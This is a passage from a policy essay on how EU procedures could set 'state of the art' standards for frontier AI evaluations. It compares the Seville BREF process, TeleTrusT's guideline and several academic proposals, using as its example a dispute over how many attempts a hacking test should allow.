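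A Commission bureau in Seville coordinates the work. For each industry it runs a working group of experts from member states, companies, environmental groups and the Commission, and together they write a reference document. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) gives the expected time for each step of a normal review:

| Step | Who does it | Months |
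|---|---|---|
| Reconvene the group and ask members what should change | Bureau | 2 |
| Agree on the scope and the data to collect | Bureau and working group | 3 |
| Collect the data | Mainly the working group | 6 |
| Write a draft | Bureau | 4–6 |
| Comment on the draft | Working group | 2–3 |
| Settle open questions at a final meeting | Bureau and working group | 3–5 |
| Write the final draft | Bureau | 4 |
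| **Total** | | **24–29** |

The final draft then goes to a permanent forum of states, industries and environmental groups, and the Commission publishes the forum's opinion. The reference document is descriptive and is not legally binding. To give its conclusions legal force, the Commission submits them to a committee of member states. If the committee votes in favour, the Commission adopts them, and national authorities must use them as the reference when they set a factory's permit conditions.

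The working group seeks consensus but can finish without it. Under the European Commission's rules, the bureau checks the data independently and drafts the conclusions. Members who disagree must give sound technical or economic arguments, and the document can record their dissent and their reasons. If members supply too little data, the bureau tells the forum and can look for the missing information itself, for example on site visits. In the hacking dispute, where a standards committee might delete the number of attempts to get agreement, a bureau like this one could write "at least ten attempts" over a provider's objection, and readers would see both the rule and the objection.

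The procedure's main weakness is that it is slow. The 24 to 29 months scheduled for a review end before the forum meets, and a new reference document takes 31 to 39 months. For large combustion plants, such as coal-fired power stations, the forum gave its opinion on 20 October 2016, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021). The Commission adopted the conclusions nine months later, on 31 July 2017. A review that keeps to its timetable can thus take about three years.

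The Commission aims to update each document within eight years of the last version, but it has sometimes taken far longer. The ceramics document dates from 2007 and is only now getting its first update, according to the trade magazine Zi's *Navigating the Ceramics Best Available Technique Reference Document Revision*. The bureau, now called EU-BRITE, scheduled the final meeting for February 2026 (EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2025)). In July 2026 the member states' committee backed changes to the 2012 procedure (EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026)).

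### Undone by a voting rule

The conclusions on large combustion plants limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride from plants of at least 50 megawatts. Poland opposed them, and the outcome of the dispute that followed depended on how to count the votes.

Until 31 March 2017, any member state could ask for a vote under the EU's older rules, which required 260 of 352 weighted votes. Poland asked for one on 30 March. The committee voted on 28 April, and the Commission applied the new rules because the deadline had passed by then. Twenty of the 28 states voted in favour. They represented 65.14% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. Hungary argued that the proposal would have failed under the old rules.

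In *Poland v Commission* (2021), the EU General Court sided with Poland, reasoning that a right to make a request until the last day would mean little if the vote also had to take place by then. The Court annulled the decision in January 2021 but kept its effects in place for up to twelve months (European Commission, 2021). The Commission appealed and, without waiting for the outcome, adopted a replacement with the same technical content on 30 November 2021.

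Because the fault was in the vote, the Commission could keep the technical work and repeat only the last stage. Splitting a procedure into stages creates more places where it can fail, but it also limits how much work is lost when one stage fails.

Poland had also complained that some limits rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data and were disproportionate, but the Court ruled only on the voting complaint, according to CMS's *BAT conclusions for large combustion plants annulled*. A provider challenging a ten-attempt minimum would probably raise the same two complaints, arguing that the supporting experiments used models unlike its own and that the extra runs cost too much. The Polish judgment gives little guidance on how a court would rule on them.

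### A rating scale for IT security

IT security has a lighter procedure. Since 2015, German law has held operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to a "state of the art" standard, and EU data protection law uses the same phrase. Neither gives a full list of measures that qualify. TeleTrusT, a German association of security companies, research institutes and public bodies, tries to provide one in a guideline. It published an English edition with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in 2019.

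TeleTrusT's experts rate each measure, such as a way of encrypting email, on how widely specialists recognise it and how well proven it is in practice. Measures that rate low on both are still at the research stage, while those that rate high on both are generally accepted rules of technology and may already be a little dated. The state of the art is the level between these two. The three levels go back to a 1978 ruling by Germany's constitutional court about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

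On TeleTrusT's scale, allowing at least ten attempts in a hacking test could plausibly have counted as state of the art in 2025, when both companies that published how many attempts they allowed in such tests reported at least ten. Tools that a laboratory released last month would still count as research. The EU Code places the state of the art at the "forefront of relevant research", so the AI Office would have to move the boundary between state of the art and research before it could use the scale.

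The guideline has no legal force, so a company can ignore it, and following it does not guarantee that a regulator or court will be satisfied. It is useful mainly because a company can cite a list written by experts when it has to justify its security to an auditor. Some of those experts also sell the products that the list recommends. Evaluators who write rules for evaluation have the same conflict of interest.

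### Three tests for a method

Eder and colleagues propose a procedure for frontier AI that is more formal than TeleTrusT's and lighter than Seville's. Their memo of 29 April 2026 comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Experts on AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

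Eder and colleagues start from the Code's definition of best practice, which depends on what providers accept. They argue that if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, a wider community that includes scholars, civil society and independent experts has to validate it. Anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art if the claim has robust support, such as peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement. A method would then have to pass three tests, which Eder and colleagues base on precedents in EU law.

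**Availability** means that providers can adopt the method. Giving a model ten attempts at a hacking task clearly qualifies. A rival's secret tools would not qualify until the rival shared enough for others to build something similar, much as a filter that only one company can make is not "available" to a factory. A company that invents a much better test and keeps it secret therefore does not raise the standard for other companies, and arguably not for itself either.

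**Verifiability** means that outsiders can check the claim, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results. The one-attempt test could also be verifiable if the provider shares its code and logs.

That leaves **proportionality** to decide the dispute. Eder and colleagues want methods at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Economists would say that a method is off this frontier if another is at least as effective and less of a burden, or more effective for the same burden. To see what this excludes, suppose that better tools raise the model's success rate from 5% to 10% per attempt and cost nothing extra:

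| Set-up | Runs needed | Chance of solving the task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, old tools | 1 | 5% | No |
| One attempt, better tools | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| Ten attempts, old tools | 10 | 40% | No |
| Ten attempts, better tools | 10 | 65% | Yes |
| Fifty attempts, better tools | 50 | Over 99% | Yes |

The comparison rules out the old tools but not the single attempt, because no other option is as cheap. To exclude the single attempt, someone has to decide how much of a model's ability a test must reveal. Eder and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to this question, under which uncertain or elevated risks justify more demanding measures even at greater cost. The principle favours more attempts for a model that might break into power grids, but it doesn't determine whether ten are enough.

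Mougan and colleagues get somewhat further by starting with a light test and requiring a more extensive one if the result is worrying. They note that the Code already links more extensive evaluation to the results of lighter tests. But someone still has to decide which results are worrying enough to require further testing, and how extensive that testing must be.

### From a submission to a register

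The memo's procedure has three steps. The first is monitoring to find areas where current practice is missing or has become inadequate. Then anyone with a solution can research it and send the evidence to the AI Office, and to others where appropriate. Finally, the Office assesses whether the proposed method passes the three tests and announces the result, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary.

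For the hacking test, monitoring might reveal that new models learn more from a failed attempt than older ones. A university could submit a curve showing how the success rate rises with repeated attempts, and a provider could submit logs showing that the curve levels off sooner for its own model. The Office could ask the panel which result applies to which kind of task, and then publish its conclusion.

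Eder and colleagues recommend that the Office issue guidance on how to assess a method's effectiveness and open secure channels for evidence. They want the panel to give opinions on contested or high-impact claims. They also want the Office to regularly collect views from leading researchers, safety institutes and its own network of evaluators. The results would go into a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The Signatory Taskforce, the group through which the Office deals with companies that signed the Code, can already tell those companies what it expects. A register would also inform researchers and outside evaluators.

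Six months from submission to publication seems realistic for an entry on the number of attempts, though the published summary of the memo sets no deadline. Seville's working groups take longer, spending six months collecting data and another four to six waiting for a draft, but that draft covers a whole industry. An entry on the number of attempts could be two pages long, and much of the data already exists in providers' logs.

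### A permanent taskforce

An earlier proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), called for a standing group of vetted independent researchers to write and update evaluation standards from within the Scientific Panel or the Act's Advisory Forum. Company experts could be members if the group sat in the Forum, but could only advise it from outside if it sat in the panel, which has to be independent of AI providers.

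The taskforce would publish new standards regularly, for instance every twelve months or after a qualified alert. It would also approve outside evaluators, review them periodically, and audit the methods and results of evaluations by providers, outside evaluators and the AI Office itself. The power to audit the AI Office is unusual. If the Office tested a model with ten attempts and poor tools, the taskforce could say so officially.

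Paskov and colleagues set out four qualities that a good evaluation needs. The Code now requires three of them: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The fourth, portability, means that different organisations can run the same evaluation on their own equipment without much engineering. The UK institute's Inspect software is an early step towards portability. With a portable version of the hacking test, a critic with access to the model could change the number of attempts from one to ten and rerun the test the same day.

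Under the proposal, providers would have to supply detailed records of every evaluation, including how many hours staff spent on it, and give access to the model's internal workings and to a version without safeguards. To protect trade secrets, researchers could work in secure rooms on the provider's premises.

Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries or be slowed by procedure. They also warn that extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators from entering a field that is short of people, and that an official standard could create a false sense that the risks are under control. The Scientific Panel has since begun work with part-time members, so a taskforce inside it would need additional paid staff for even half of these duties.

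### Who should build which test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements for building a test. A safety institute can build it alone, build it with contractors, or pay outsiders to build it independently, and a company can build its own. An institute working alone can use classified information and stay independent of companies, but this is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop. Companies have the necessary skills and access but also the most obvious conflict of interest.

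They announce nine criteria for choosing among these arrangements in the abstract and set out eight in the text. Four depend on the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is;
- whether the work needs classified information;
- how urgently the test is needed;
- how strongly the builder's own interests favour preventing the harm.

The other four depend on the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs;
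- what the test costs to develop;
- which technical skills it takes;
- how easily a public body can verify that the test works.

These criteria support choosing a test's builder in two stages, first identifying who can build it and then picking the most suitable of them by speed and independence. A builder with a conflict of interest is more acceptable if a public body would notice a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. It may involve classified data and deep access to the model, and they recommend that public bodies do the work themselves. For a study of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological information, they recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to build tests that others can verify. They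 recommend the same for hacking tests that need no access to the model's internal workings. The break-in task is one of these, so several teams would build versions of it, and large differences between their scores would show how much the scores depend on the set-up.

The criteria allocate the work of making tests, while Eder's procedure is meant to settle which of several finished tests providers should use, so the two proposals fit together well. Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both. Lisa Soder worked on the Eder memo and the taskforce paper, so their agreement on the need for a standing EU procedure is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected authors.

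### Would a register freeze the methods in it?

A list of approved methods can outlive its usefulness, as the 2007 ceramics document has. This would happen much sooner in AI. FrontierMath's hardest section stopped being useful after 14 months, when a Seville review would still have been at the drafting stage.

Eder and colleagues respond by proposing continuous monitoring and a channel through which anyone can submit a better method. This should add new methods, but it is less certain to remove old ones. Researchers gain a reputation by proposing methods, while few people have a reason to spend months proving that someone else's is obsolete. The published summary of the memo includes no review dates. An expiry date would reverse the burden of proof, because an entry would lapse after, say, twelve months unless somebody showed that it still worked.

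A register could also freeze practice by making the listed method the safe choice. A provider's lawyers will prefer the register's ten attempts to an unlisted method that the provider's engineers consider better. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly worry that official guidelines that sound too certain could discourage outside developers from experimenting. The Code requires "at least" state-of-the-art evaluations, which leaves room for better ones, so the Office could accept any method that a provider shows to be as good as the listed one. It could also warn companies of what may be expected of them next, as Seville does in its chapter on "emerging techniques".

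### What can be public?

Publishing a test in full could help attackers and let future models learn the answers. Under the memo's proposal, providers could meet the availability test through partial disclosure, and the register would restrict access to sensitive details. This works well for the hacking dispute because a rule that evaluators must allow ten attempts gives an attacker no useful information, and the tasks can stay secret.

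A provider must know a method to use it, but one that sees the secret tasks could train its model on them. The restricted part of the register would therefore need at least two levels, so that providers could read about the method while a safety institute or another trusted evaluator kept the tasks. Each restriction also makes the register harder to verify, because fewer people can look for mistakes. Eder and colleagues accept some secrecy for the sake of security, but they don't specify in their summary who would get access or who would decide.

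### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Much of the best evidence is in providers' logs, and providers have reasons both to share it and to withhold it. If a company finds that fifty attempts reveal far more than ten, reporting this would make its own next evaluation more expensive. But it might report a method that is cheap for it to run and expensive for its competitors. The evidence that reaches the Office could therefore be incomplete and skewed.

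With the memo's secure channels, companies can no longer cite the fear of leaks as an excuse for withholding their results, but the channels give them no incentive to share. Companies can keep the standard where it is by withholding results, and the verifiability test makes this more effective, because a method that only the company can check will not qualify.

The Seville process handles this somewhat better. Members of a working group commit to delivering data by a deadline, and the bureau reports what is missing. Many factories run similar equipment, so one that refuses to help can rarely hide what is possible. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each refusal leaves a large gap. The AI Office can demand information to check whether a provider complies with the Act, and it may learn a great deal that way. But it has to protect trade secrets, so it could not simply copy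 what it learned into a public register. Paskov and colleagues address the gap more directly by asking providers to commit in advance to providing access and documentation.

### The Office as editor of its own rulebook

The AI Office enforces the standard, and under the memo it would also decide what goes into the register. Eder and colleagues reduce the conflict between these duties by letting anyone submit evidence, requiring methods to be open to scrutiny and giving the panel a formal role. These are useful checks on careless or arbitrary decisions, but they are weaker if the Office prefers not to decide, because the panel helps only "where necessary" and the Office makes the final assessment.

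This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the expert community determines the state of the art. Suppose three independent teams show that giving a model only one attempt misses most of what it can do, and the Office leaves the one-attempt test in the register. By the memo's definition, the test is no longer state of the art. But a provider would cite the register, and the Office would find it hard to fine it for relying on the Office's own list.

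The Commission also has several roles in the Seville process, where it runs the bureau, chairs the forum and adopts the conclusions. But the forum's opinion is public, and member states vote on the conclusions before they become binding. Poland was able to challenge the result in court because it was a formal decision. A register entry would probably count as guidance, which a provider could contest only once the Office relied on it in a binding decision.

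A vote of member states on every entry would provide a stronger check, but it would slow the register and invite bargaining over technical questions. Paskov and colleagues' idea of auditing the Office's own evaluations is more practical, though it would be a weaker check if the Commission appointed and paid the auditors. A more modest safeguard would require the Office to answer each serious submission within a fixed time and publish its reasons, along with any panel opinion it did not follow. The three teams and a judge could then see why the Office had rejected the teams' evidence.
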